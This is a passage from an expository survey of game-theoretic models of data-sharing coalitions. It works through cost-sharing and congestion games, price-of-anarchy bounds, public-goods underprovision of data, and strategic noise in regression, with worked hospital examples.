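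Some prices depend on who the users are, for instance when a vendor charges companies more than universities. Equal splitting then generalises naturally to the Shapley value, under which each user pays the average amount it adds to the price over all possible orders of arrival. According to *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014), the H_n bound still holds if the presence of other users never increases the amount a user adds to the price. Without that condition, the proven bound rises to n × H_n.

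A rule that uses more information can eliminate the two-vendor trap. The coalition could announce that anyone who uses the expensive vendor will owe at least €10,001. Each owner would then prefer to buy from the cheap vendor, even alone, so nobody would pay the surcharge. *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* (Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) designs rules of this kind, which take account of all the available links and may overcharge for some. When two or more players all have the same needs, these rules can bring the price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 1. When players start from different points, however, the price of anarchy under any such rule grows at least as fast as √n, or at least as fast as n if the rule may not overcharge.

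In *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*, Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant prove that equal splitting is optimal for networks with one-way links, among the splitting rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium. The case for a different rule therefore depends on knowing something about the particular coalition, such as which vendors it can choose from.

### Which data coalitions fit

The model suits non-rival data, which many owners can use at once without reducing its value to one another. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (2019) builds its account of data sharing on the same property. The cost must also be fixed, or at least rise by less with each new user, and the owners must be choosing between sources. A joint licence fits well, and so does mapping several hospitals' records onto one vocabulary, if only those who share the cost can use the result.

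The cost-sharing game does not fit the three hospitals estimating recovery times, because they chose how many records to collect. In the game, a bundle either meets an owner's needs or does not, and nobody can buy a little less of it.

The model is also a poor fit when accuracy depends on who contributes, as it does for Donahue and Kleinberg. Redko and Laclau (2019), in *On Fair Cost Sharing Games in Machine Learning*, nevertheless apply it to hospitals that can either train a model on their own labelled MRI scans or pool their scans with others. In one version, they add up the errors that all the hospitals would suffer with the pooled model and divide the total among those who join, as if it were a licence fee. But a hospital can't transfer some of its diagnostic errors to another, and the errors would change if some hospitals stayed out.

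In Redko and Laclau's other version, the cost is the number of samples needed to reach an accuracy target, which is easier to share. They use the H_n bound to limit how much more the hospitals need when they all work alone than when they pool, but the bound applies only to the best equilibrium. Suppose ten hospitals would need 1,000 scans each if they worked alone, or 3,000 in total if they pooled. Working alone is an equilibrium because no hospital would label 3,000 scans by itself. It takes 10,000 scans, 3.3 times the optimum, which is more than H_10 (about 2.9). Pooling, at 300 scans each, is also an equilibrium, and the bound applies to it. For hospitals that have not yet managed to coordinate, the relevant bound is n.

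Non-rivalry can fail even when the data is easy to copy. If the owners share a team of annotators or a computing cluster, each new user may lengthen the queue for everyone else. That would raise the others' costs, whereas another user sharing a licence would lower them.

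## When contributors crowd a shared resource

Members of a data coalition may have to queue for a shared team of annotators, a computing cluster or a review board that must approve every project. Congestion games model such services, where each extra user makes the others wait longer or pay more.

As in the cost-sharing game, each owner chooses one of the bundles that meet its needs. If x_r owners use service r, each bears a cost c_r(x_r), which never falls as x_r grows. This cost might be a fee or the value of the days lost in a queue. An owner's cost is the sum over the services in its bundle, and the group's cost is Σ x_r × c_r(x_r) over all services. The group's cost is a procurement cost and leaves out the error cost, because each owner gets the same work done whichever bundle it picks.

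### Pigou's example as a labelling pool

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920, with two roads between the same two places. In a data version of his example, 1,000 clinics each have a batch of scans to label. A clinic can label its batch in-house, which costs €100 in staff time, or send it to a shared pool of annotators. The only cost of using the pool is delay, which comes to €100 × x per user when a fraction x of the clinics use it.

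The pool never costs a clinic more than €100, even when everyone uses it, so every clinic sends its batch there and pays €100. If a planner sent only a fraction x of the batches to the pool, the average cost would be €100 × (x² + 1 − x), which is lowest when x is ½. The half using the pool would then pay €50 each and the other half €100, an average of €75. The price of anarchy is therefore 100/75, or 4/3.

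Roughgarden (2007) points out in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* that the planner's split helps half the users and harms nobody. The clinics still wouldn't keep to it, because one that labels in-house for €100 could switch to the pool and pay about €50. Its batch would cost each of the 500 clinics already there another 10 cents, or €50 in total, but the switching clinic has no reason to take that into account.

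Giving owners an extra option can make them all worse off. Suppose each clinic needs its scans labelled and checked. For each task, a clinic can work in-house for €100 or use a shared team for €100 × x, where x is the fraction of clinics using that team. The two shared teams use incompatible file formats, so a clinic can use only one of them. The clinics split evenly, and each pays €50 for one task and €100 for the other. Then someone writes a free converter that lets clinics use both teams. Neither team ever costs more than working in-house, so every clinic uses both, and each pays €200 instead of €150. This is a data version of Braess's paradox, which comes from a 1968 example about roads.

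### Many small owners

No clinic in these examples has a noticeable effect on the queue by itself. For players this small, Pigou's example is the worst case if costs are linear (of the form ax + b, with a and b not negative). Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio then never exceeds 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) shows that, under mild conditions, complicated networks have no higher worst-case ratio than simple ones for other kinds of cost too. A coalition with dozens of services therefore has the same worst-case ratio as one with a single pool and an in-house alternative.

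The ratio depends much more on how steeply costs rise. Suppose the delay in the pool costs €100 × x¹⁰, which is negligible until nearly all the clinics use it. All the clinics still use the pool and pay €100 each. Sending 21% of them elsewhere would cut the average cost to about €28. For polynomial costs of degree p, the ratio is at most 1/(1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)). This bound is about 1.63 for quadratic costs and 1.90 for cubic ones, and it grows without limit, roughly in proportion to p/ln p.

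A queue describes a review board better. If a board can handle u applications a month and x arrive, a standard queueing model gives an average delay of 1/(u − x) months. Roughgarden proves that the price of anarchy is then at most ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))), where u is now the capacity of the smallest board and R is the total number of applications a month. If every board can handle 10 applications a month, the bound is 1.21 when 5 arrive in total, 2.08 when 9 arrive and 5.5 when 9.9 arrive. Spare capacity therefore limits the damage from selfish choices. *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2016) uses bounds of this type to justify the common practice of building communication networks with more capacity than they need.

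### A few large owners

Many data coalitions have only dozens of members, so one member can noticeably lengthen a queue. In *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) prove that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 for any finite number of players, if costs are linear and each player adds the same load.

Three players are enough to reach this bound. To adapt their example, suppose three hospitals each have an annotation team and a computing cluster, which the others may also use. If a team or cluster has x users, each user spends x days on it. Each hospital can use its own team and cluster, or it can split its labelling between the other two hospitals' teams and use the next hospital's cluster. If all three use their own services, each spends 1 + 1 = 2 days. If all three use the others' services, every team has two users and every cluster has one,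 so each hospital spends 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 days. No hospital gains by switching back while the others don't, because it would be the third user of its team and the second user of its cluster, which also takes 3 + 2 = 5 days.

The ratio for two players never exceeds 2. If all N players can choose from the same bundles, the bound is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), or about 2.29 for ten players.

When each owner needs only one service, such as a single annotation team, and may use only certain teams, the worst case is still 5/2. *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2010) shows this, and also that the worst case falls to about 2.01 if the teams are all equally fast. An earlier result gives 4/3 if every owner may use every team. A coalition could therefore reduce the worst case by dropping rules about who may use which team. This helps much less when owners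 need combinations of services. *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (Hao and Michini, 2023) shows that for polynomial costs in networks, the worst case is nearly as bad when all players have the same options as when they have different ones.

### Proving the 5/2 bound

In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) presents the proof as an example of a general method he calls a smoothness argument. Let C be the total cost of any equilibrium and C* the total cost of the cheapest plan. Suppose a service with cost ax + b has z users in the equilibrium and y in the plan.

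In an equilibrium, no owner gains by switching alone to its own bundle in the plan, so C is at most the sum of what each owner would pay after such a switch. If one owner switches, the service has at most z + 1 users, including that owner. Since y owners have the service in their planned bundles, the service adds at most y × (a(z + 1) + b) to the sum.

The next step is an inequality that holds for all non-negative integers:

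y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The inequality is obvious when y is 0. When y is 1, it rearranges to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which is true for every integer z, though not for z = 1.5. When y is 2 or more, the right side minus the left side is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals (11/12)y² − y, which is positive.

Multiplying the inequality by a and adding the terms in b gives

y × (a(z + 1) + b) ≤ (5/3) × y(ay + b) + (1/3) × z(az + b).

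Here y(ay + b) is the service's cost to the group in the plan, and z(az + b) is its cost in the equilibrium. Summing over all services gives C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C, so C ≤ (5/2)C*.

The three-hospital example reaches the bound because its loads make the two sides of the integer inequality equal, which happens when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2. Each service has one user in the plan, so y is 1. In the equilibrium, each cluster has one user and each team has two, so z is 1 or 2.

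The same method gives a bound of 4/3 when there are many small owners. This is lower than the earlier bound only because an owner with a negligible load does not lengthen the queue it joins, so z + 1 becomes z. Since (y − z/2)² is never negative, yz ≤ y² + z²/4 for all y and z. It follows that C ≤ C* + C/4, and so C ≤ (4/3)C*.

### Owners who randomise or learn

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to compare each owner's cost with what it would be if that owner switched to its bundle in the plan. That bundle does not depend on what the other owners do. The remaining steps are arithmetic and hold for every outcome, equilibrium or not.

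In a mixed equilibrium, an owner's average cost is no higher than if it always used its planned bundle. Averaging the other inequalities over the possible outcomes again gives 5/2, so the bound covers mixed equilibria.

The 5/2 bound also covers owners who learn by trial and error. Suppose hospitals send a new batch of scans for labelling every month and switch labelling teams when a queue gets too long. They may never settle into an equilibrium. But suppose each hospital's average cost over time is no higher than it would have been with any one fixed choice, which several simple learning algorithms guarantee in the long run. Roughgarden proves that the group's average cost is then at most 5/2 times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks to zero. If each owner's cost is instead within 10% of what its best alternative would cost, the same argument gives a bound of about 2.9.

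Owners may not know what the others need. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) extends smoothness bounds to this case, provided that the owners' private circumstances are statistically independent. The bounds do not extend in general to correlated circumstances, which might arise when hospitals have deadlines from the same funder.

Bounds that rely on other methods may fail when owners choose at random. One example is the 4/3 bound for owners who each use one team, with every team open to all. Suppose four hospitals choose among six teams, and a team with x users takes x days to serve each of them. If the hospitals choose different teams, each waits one day. If each hospital picks a team at random, it shares that team with an average of 0.5 other hospitals, so its expected wait is 1.5 days. This is an equilibrium because every team offers the same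 expected wait, and its ratio of 1.5 is higher than 4/3.

### What a coordinator can achieve

Congestion games, like the cost-sharing games of the previous section, have a potential function. It is the sum over services of c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(x_r). With linear costs, it lies between half the group's cost and the full cost, so by the same reasoning, at least one equilibrium costs no more than twice the optimum.

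In *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) lowered the bound on the price of stability to 1.6 by also using the condition that no owner gains by switching to its planned bundle. Caragiannis and colleagues used the same condition to lower the bound to 1 + √3/3, or about 1.58. This bound cannot be lowered further, because Christodoulou and Koutsoupias construct games whose price of stability comes arbitrarily close to it. In these games, each player has a bundle that is best for it whatever the others do, so a coordinator could not change the players' choices just by proposing a better plan.

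Georgoulaki and colleagues study owners who negotiate how to divide the cost of a crowded service, which is x² in total for x users, or x each if split equally. With suitable payments, the cheapest plan is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability falls to 1. But the worst equilibrium can be much worse than under equal splitting. Suppose ten owners all use the same team, at a total cost of €100. One has no alternative and pays €91. The other nine pay €1 each, and each could switch to its own idle team for €1. Nobody gains by switching, although using separate teams would cost only €10 in total. If no owner may pay more than the extra cost it causes, here €19, the price of anarchy is 17/3, whatever the number of owners.

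### Steep costs and unequal owners

One hospital may send ten times as many scans as another. The weighted version of the game accounts for this by defining the load on a service as the total size of its users' jobs and weighting each owner's cost by its size in the group's total. The bound on the price of anarchy for linear costs then rises from 2.5 to about 2.62. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018) gives the known bound for polynomial costs of degree d as g^(d+1), where g is the positive solution of (g + 1)^d = g^(d+1).

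| Highest power of the load in the cost | Many small owners | A finite number of owners of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 277 |

The worst case grows at a similar rate when owners are equal in size. But a coordinator can help equal-sized owners much more, because their best equilibrium costs at most d + 1 times the optimum. Christodoulou and colleagues show that when sizes differ, the cost of even the best equilibrium, relative to the optimum, can grow exponentially with d. Their examples use sizes that grow geometrically from one owner to the next, which would be unusual in a coalition of similar hospitals.

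### Can these bounds apply to data?

The bounds assume fixed demand, so each clinic in Pigou's example has to get its batch labelled somewhere. If clinics could drop their batches instead, a slow pool might lead them to contribute less data. That would shorten the queue and lower the procurement cost, but it would also make the pooled result less accurate. A contract that specifies how many labelled scans each member must supply would prevent this.

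They also assume that costs depend only on the load. This is reasonable if batches of the same size take about the same time, but it fails if one hospital's scans are so ambiguous that they hold up everyone else's, or if the annotators favour some members over others.

The congestion-game assumption that causes the most trouble for data coalitions is that an additional user never helps the others. An owner's records usually make the shared estimate more accurate for everyone. Privacy costs that grow with the size of the coalition resemble congestion, but a larger coalition also brings this gain in accuracy. An owner can therefore lower the others' costs by contributing data, while a user in a congestion game can lower them only by leaving a queue.

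In the example of hospitals estimating recovery times, the contribution decision can push the ratio above both bounds. The ratio was 1.15 with three hospitals. Suppose there are 25, and hospital A is still the cheapest source at €1 per record. A still supplies 60 records, so the social cost is €60 for the records plus €60 in errors for each hospital, or €1,560 in total. A planner would have A supply 300 records, which would reduce each hospital's error cost to €12 and the social cost to €600. The ratio is therefore 2.6, which is above 5/2. With 100 hospitals, it is about 5.

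Crowding can also be harmless when contributions benefit others. Suppose every clinic receives the labels from the shared pool in Pigou's example, while in-house labels stay private. If each batch in the pool is worth €100 in total to the other clinics, a planner would send every batch there, as the clinics do on their own. The selfish outcome is then optimal, although the ratio would still be 4/3 if we counted only labelling and delay costs.

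The figures 4/3 and 5/2 can therefore apply to the members' choice of where to get the work done, once they have agreed on their contributions, but not to how much data selfish owners will contribute. They also cover only the costs of the crowded services. If those costs make up a fifth of the lowest achievable social cost and selfish choices don't affect the rest, a ratio of 5/2 for the services raises the social cost by at most 30%.

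## Accuracy as a public good: why selfish owners supply too little data

If every owner uses the same estimate, its accuracy is a public good. An owner who supplies more data improves the estimate for everyone but cannot charge the others for it. For the hospitals estimating average recovery time, the price of anarchy was 1.15 with three hospitals and 2.6 with 25, based on a formula that depends only on the number of owners.

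### The ratio for identical owners

Suppose that n owners can each produce records at a cost of c per record. Owner i supplies x_i records, and X is the total. Each owner also loses s/X because the estimate is inaccurate, so owner i's cost is

c·x_i + s/X.

For the hospitals, s is 3,600, which is the variance of recovery times multiplied by the €1 each hospital loses per unit of variance.

An extra record costs its owner c and lowers that owner's error cost by about s/X². If X is below √(s/c), the saving exceeds the cost, so any owner would gain by supplying more. If X is above it, anyone who supplies data would gain by supplying less. X therefore equals √(s/c) in equilibrium.

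A planner minimises the cost to the whole group, cX + ns/X. An extra record still costs c but saves ns/X², because all n owners benefit. The best total is √(ns/c), which is √n times what selfish owners supply.

Putting these totals into the group's cost gives:

- selfish owners: √(sc) for data and √(sc) in errors for each owner, or (n + 1)√(sc) in total
- planner: √(nsc) for data and √(nsc) in errors for the whole group, or 2√(nsc) in total

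The price of anarchy is the first total divided by the second, (n + 1)/(2√n).

| Owners | Data collected ÷ optimal amount | Error cost ÷ optimal error cost | Social cost ÷ optimal social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 32 | 15.8 |

The owners can divide the √(s/c) records in any way, so there are many equilibria. They all have the same social cost, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, and a coordinator can't lower the cost just by proposing a different equilibrium. If unit costs differ, as they do for the hospitals, the formula still holds with c as the lowest unit cost, because the selfish group and the planner would both get all their data from the cheapest source.

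*Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) points out that in a very large group, any one person may provide almost none of a public good. Here, the average contribution per owner shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but the total stays the same. For example, three hospitals collect 60 records in total, and 1,000 hospitals also collect 60 in total.

The price of anarchy can be much lower if one owner loses far more from inaccuracy than the others. Suppose one of the 25 hospitals loses €9 per unit of variance instead of €1, and can produce records for €1 each. It will supply 180 records by itself, three times the previous total, and the other 24 will use them for free. A planner would collect about 345 records. The social cost is €840 in equilibrium and about €689 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy falls from 2.6 to 1.22.

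### Lower spending and larger errors

With 25 identical hospitals, selfish choice reduces spending on data from the optimal €300 to €60. With n identical hospitals, it reduces spending to 1/√n of the optimal level. The claim that selfishness raises procurement cost is therefore false in this model. The selfish coalition saves €240 on data, but its members lose €1,200 to additional errors, which a funder who looked only at the budget would miss.

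The claim can be true if accuracy is held fixed and the owners differ, as with X, Y and Z. Procaccia and colleagues show that when owners need different kinds of data, even the best equilibrium can require far more samples than the optimum.

Selfish pooling is still better than no pooling. If each of the 25 hospitals could produce data at €1 per record but had to work alone, each would collect 60 records and bear a cost of €120, for a total of €3,000. Selfish pooling lowers the total to €1,560, entirely because the hospitals collect 60 records between them instead of 60 each. The optimum is €600, so selfish pooling achieves 60% of the possible saving. For n owners, this share is (√n + 1)/(2√n), which is always more than half.

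The problem arises before owners collect their data. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) explains that once they have collected it, giving everyone access to all of it is best for the group.

### Choosing how precise to be

In the game that Ioannidis and Loiseau introduced, owners choose how much noise to add to their data, and the analyst can estimate several quantities at once. Each owner has public features, such as age and weight, and one private value, such as a test result. The analyst wants a linear formula that predicts the private value from the features. Everyone would benefit from an accurate formula, which could lead to a treatment, for instance, but revealing an exact test result might raise an owner's insurance premiums.

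Each person therefore picks a precision λ_i, which is 1 divided by the variance of the value they report. Adding noise lowers the precision. Precision can also represent the amount of data, since the average of m records with variance σ² has precision m/σ². *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis and also applies it to people who save effort by giving careless answers.

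The analyst fits the formula by generalised least squares, a standard method that gives more weight to more precise data. The uncertainty of the result is a matrix, V, which contains the variance of each estimated coefficient and the correlations between their errors. A function F turns this matrix into a single error cost, for example by adding up the variances. Person i's total cost is

c_i(λ_i) + F(V),

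where c_i(λ_i), the disclosure cost, is what it costs that person to supply data of precision λ_i. When everyone has the same features and the analyst estimates a single number, V is 1 divided by the total precision. With a constant cost per unit of precision, this is the game of the previous example.

The game has a simple potential function:

Φ = c_1(λ_1) + … + c_n(λ_n) + F(V).

If one person changes their precision, nobody else's disclosure cost changes, so Φ changes by the same amount as that person's own cost. The social cost, C, is the same sum with n × F(V) in place of F(V), because all n people bear the error. Selfish owners in this game collectively minimise Φ, so they choose the precisions a planner would choose if only one person bore the error.

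Ioannidis and Loiseau assume that disclosure costs are strictly convex, so each further unit of precision costs more than the last. Φ is then bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. This point is the only equilibrium apart from the degenerate ones with infinite error discussed earlier. If people start with a finite amount of noise and keep adjusting it to lower their own costs, they converge to this equilibrium.

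Gast and colleagues state that the equilibrium is also unique when costs are merely convex, which includes a constant cost per record. The hospitals are a counterexample, because they can divide their 60 records in many ways. This doesn't affect the price of anarchy, because Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources*, prove that all the equilibria have the same error cost. The equilibria also have the same Φ, so they must have the same total disclosure cost.

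### Bounding the ratio

The potential function gives a quick proof that the ratio never exceeds n. C includes the error n times and Φ includes it once, so Φ ≤ C ≤ nΦ for any choice of precisions. The equilibrium minimizes Φ, so Φ there is at most its value at the social optimum, which is at most the optimal social cost, C*. The social cost in equilibrium is at most n times the equilibrium's Φ, and so at most n × C*.

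This bound is usually far too high. To reach it, the owners would have to spend nothing on data in equilibrium and suffer no errors at the optimum. Gast and colleagues prove a lower bound on efficiency loss and a matching upper bound in terms of two numbers:

- p measures how steeply disclosure costs rise. Multiplying an owner's precision by a factor a > 1 multiplies its disclosure cost by at least a^p. A constant cost per record gives p = 1.
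- q measures how steeply the error cost rises. Multiplying the variance by a multiplies the error cost by a^q. If an owner's loss is proportional to the variance, q = 1. If it is proportional to the square of the variance, q = 2.

The price of anarchy, again ignoring degenerate equilibria, is then at most n^(q/(p+q)).

To prove this, take the planner's solution and divide everyone's precision by n^(1/(p+q)). The total disclosure cost falls by a factor of at least n^(p/(p+q)), while the error cost rises by a factor of n^(q/(p+q)). For this scaled-down solution,

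Φ ≤ (disclosure costs at the optimum)/n^(p/(p+q)) + n^(q/(p+q)) × F(V) at the optimum.

The two exponents add up to 1, so n^(q/(p+q)) equals n divided by n^(p/(p+q)), and the right-hand side is therefore C*/n^(p/(p+q)). The equilibrium's Φ is at most this, and its social cost is at most n times its Φ, so its social cost is at most n^(q/(p+q)) × C*.

With 25 hospitals, p and q are both 1, and the planner's 300 records shrink by a factor of 5 to 60. With 60 records, Φ is €120, a fifth of the optimal social cost of €600. The last step multiplies €120 by 25 to get €3,000, or five times the optimum. This is higher than the true social cost of €1,560 because the multiplication includes the €60 spent on data 25 times instead of once.

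Gast and colleagues call their bound tight, which is true of how fast it grows with n. Their example has identical owners who estimate one number and whose costs are exact powers. The ratio in that game works out at

(pn + q)/((p + q) × n^(p/(p+q))).

For large n, this approaches p/(p + q) times the bound, or half the bound when p and q are equal. Roussillon and colleagues state that some games come within any chosen percentage of the bound, but they rely on this same example, which doesn't do so when the group is large.

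| p | q | Bound on the ratio | Bound for 25 owners | Actual ratio for 25 identical owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(1/2) | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | n^(1/3) | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | n^(1/4) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2 | n^(2/3) | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10 | n^(10/11) | 18.7 | 2.4 |

For 25 identical owners with costs of this form, the ratio never exceeds about 3.1, whatever p and q are, and for 100 owners the maximum is about 8.3. Gast and colleagues conclude that very steep error costs are the worst case, because the bound approaches n as q increases, but this is misleading for a coalition of ordinary size.

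Karimireddy and colleagues use a learning curve for machine learning in which the loss of accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of records. This corresponds to q = ½. The theorem excludes values of q below 1, but the same proof works when owners care about a single number of this kind. With a constant cost per record, the ratio for 25 owners is then about 2.0.

### Why a constant cost per record is the worst case

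Disclosure costs in these models are convex, so p is at least 1. For a given q, the bound is highest when p is 1, so a constant cost per record is the worst case.

If costs rise steeply, an owner's first few units of precision cost almost nothing. Nearly everyone then supplies a little, even if others already supply a lot, and each new member adds to the total. With a constant cost per record, the first records are no cheaper than later ones, so nobody has a reason to contribute more once the total reaches the amount that one owner would want.

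Steep costs also narrow the gap that free-riding leaves between the equilibrium precision and the precision a planner would choose. With q = 1 and 25 identical owners, the planner wants five times the equilibrium precision if p is 1, but only 2.9 times if p is 2.

The worst case, p = 1, is realistic. It arises when an owner reports an average of measurements that each cost the same amount, because, as Roussillon and colleagues note, the precision of an average is proportional to the number of measurements. They expect costs to rise faster than precision when the data comes from computer simulations, where greater precision may require a disproportionate increase in computing time.

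Privacy costs are harder to classify. In the formula of Bassily and colleagues, the noise has a variance of 2/ε², so precision is roughly proportional to ε² when noise dominates. A privacy cost proportional to ε² would then be linear in precision, but one proportional to ε would rise more slowly than linearly, and the theorem would not cover it. The theorem also does not cover a hospital that must spend heavily on converting its records to a common format before sharing any, since each further record is then much cheaper than the first.

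Convex costs have a disadvantage too, because they spread data collection across the wrong people. To fit a formula efficiently, an analyst needs more data from some people than from others. For example, patients at either end of the age range reveal more about the slope of a line relating recovery time to age than patients in the middle do. The most efficient allocation of data collection is called an optimal design. Roussillon and colleagues prove that with linear costs, selfish owners supply too little data but in the proportions of an optimal design, so anyone whose features have no place in that design contributes nothing.

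With convex costs, every owner contributes something, including those whose data is of little use. Roussillon and colleagues illustrate this with ten owners and a cubic curve over the points from −10 to 10. An optimal design takes no data at the midpoint. The equilibrium is close to that design when p is 1.01, but when p is 1.2 or 3, the owners supply more precision at the midpoint than anywhere else.

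### When more owners hardly improve the estimate

In ordinary statistics, doubling the number of participants halves the variance of an estimate. Roussillon and colleagues ask whether this still holds when participants choose how precise their data is. In their version of the game, owners know how common each combination of features is, but not which one each other owner has. This suits large groups, whose members are unlikely to know everyone else's details.

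If all n owners have the same disclosure cost, λ^p for precision λ, each one's precision in equilibrium is proportional to n^(−(1+q)/(p+q)), so the total precision is proportional to n^((p−1)/(p+q)). When p is 1, the total stays constant and the estimate never improves, however many people join. An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the data grows. Generalised least squares is consistent under standard conditions when precisions are fixed, but not when selfish owners have linear costs.

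Some of this decline would happen even without selfishness, because a planner would also ask each owner for less as the group grew. Roussillon and colleagues compare the equilibrium with a group whose members each supply a fixed precision, which makes the loss look larger than it would in a comparison with a planner. With q = 1, the total precision from 1,000 owners, as a multiple of what one owner would supply alone, is as follows:

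| Disclosure cost | Selfish owners | Planner | Everyone supplies as much as they would alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to precision (p = 1) | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to its square (p = 2) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to its cube (p = 3) | 32 | 178 | 1,000 |

Suppose a researcher needs ten times the precision that one owner would supply alone. If every owner supplied as much as they would alone, ten owners would be enough. With selfish owners and quadratic costs, the researcher would need 1,000, and with linear costs, no number would be enough. Roussillon and colleagues therefore advise researchers with a precision target to recruit more participants than standard formulas suggest, and to look for ways of giving participants non-linear costs.

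Real owners have different cost functions. Roussillon and colleagues prove that if every owner's costs rise at least as fast as some power above 1, and the costs stay within fixed limits, the error still shrinks to zero as n grows, though more slowly than with fixed precisions. When all the powers are the same, the error shrinks at the same rate as for identical owners. When the powers differ, the theorem gives only a range for the rate, and Roussillon and colleagues leave open whether the true rate can vary that much.

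This failure is not apparent from the price of anarchy. When p and q both equal 1, the selfish owners' estimate does not improve at all as n grows, but the price of anarchy grows only at a rate of roughly √n/2. Even a planner's estimate improves slowly in this case, with its variance falling as 1/√n.

### What the analyst can do and needs to know

Aitken's theorem shows that, for fixed precisions, generalised least squares has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimator. Ioannidis and Loiseau concluded that a version of this also held for selfish owners. Gast and colleagues correct them by showing that an estimator slightly worse for fixed precisions can give a more accurate result, because it changes how much noise people add.

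Their simplest example has two people with the same features but very different disclosure costs. The usual estimator averages their reports, weighted by precision. The alternative shifts a small, fixed amount of weight from one report to the other. This adds an error that grows with the noise in the reports, which gives both people another reason to keep their noise down. One person then supplies more precise data and the other slightly less precise data, and the estimate improves overall. If the shift is too large, the added error outweighs this benefit.

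The improvement is very small in all the examples that Gast and colleagues calculate, and they prove an upper limit on it. If everyone's disclosure costs rise with the same power of precision, the usual estimator is already the best one. An analyst therefore gains little from changing the estimator, compared with what selfish owners lose by supplying too little data.

Generalised least squares also requires the analyst to know how noisy each report is. Gast and colleagues suggest this assumption is reasonable if a trusted third party adds the noise. For instance, a hospital might store patients' data and release it to researchers at whatever precision each patient allows.

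The analyst could instead use ordinary least squares, which gives every report the same weight. Roussillon and colleagues show that the error then changes with n in much the same way, but that a single reluctant owner can ruin the estimate. One extremely noisy report among 25 makes a simple average useless, whereas generalised least squares would give that report almost no weight.

All these results assume that owners want an accurate estimate and don't try to bias it with the noise they add. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) studies people who misreport their values to pull the fitted line towards their own data, and finds that the price of anarchy can be unbounded. One of its proofs uses data that ordinary least squares would fit perfectly. The lowest achievable error is then zero, so any error in equilibrium makes the ratio infinite.

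## Reaching an accuracy target at least cost

If each owner needs the model to reach a fixed level of accuracy, as a hospital might before it can use a diagnostic tool, selfish owners can't save money by accepting a worse model. They may instead overspend, because too much of the data comes from owners whose records are expensive or of little use to the others.

### What each owner needs

Procaccia and colleagues take their target from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A model is approximately correct if its error rate is at most some small number ε. No finite random sample can guarantee this, since it might miss something important, so a PAC learner only has to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95% chance of collecting data that produces a model with an error rate of 1% or less.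 This must hold whatever the correct labels are.

Owner i labels m_i records at a cost of c_i each. A server pools the records and trains one model, which each owner then applies to its own cases. The planner's problem is to

minimise c_1m_1 + c_2m_2 + … + c_km_k,

subject to all k owners meeting the target on their own cases. The sum is the procurement cost. Each owner minimises only its own term, c_im_i, subject to meeting its own target.

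In the earlier game with X, Y and Z, any 100 records were enough. Here it matters who supplies them, because a record usually helps its own owner most. Procaccia and colleagues checked this by training models on different mixtures of two people's handwriting samples, repeating each test 100 times. For a given number of samples, the model's loss on one writer's characters fell steadily as that writer's share of the training data rose.

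Procaccia and colleagues show that an owner whose preference is smoother than an all-or-nothing target still behaves as if it had one. It stops at the accuracy where another record would cost more than it is worth. Hospital A, for example, behaves as if it had a target of 60 records.

This argument covers only an owner's own decision. If a planner adopted A's 60 records as the target, it would be optimal for A to supply them all, and the price of anarchy would be 1. The true figure was 1.15, because a planner who counts everyone's errors wants 104 records. The model therefore suits coalitions whose accuracy requirement is set by an outside party, such as a regulator. In other coalitions, it leaves out the loss from supplying too little data.

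### One record each, or 149 from one owner

Procaccia and colleagues give an example with two owners, Alice and Bob, and two kinds of case. The model gets a kind right only if its training data include a labelled example of that kind. With ε = 0.01, the first kind makes up 98% of Alice's cases and 2% of Bob's, and the second kind makes up the rest. A model that gets an owner's rarer kind wrong has a 2% error rate for that owner, which is too high, so both owners need examples of both kinds.

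If Alice and Bob each label one random record, they get both kinds about 96% of the time, which satisfies δ = 0.05. No plan with fewer than two records could work.

Now suppose Bob labels nothing. The probability that Alice has not seen the second kind after m records is 0.98^m, which first drops below 5% when m is 149. If meeting the target is worth the cost of 149 records to her, this is an equilibrium, because she would miss the target with 148 records and Bob already meets his for free. With equal unit costs, the coalition pays 74.5 times the optimum.

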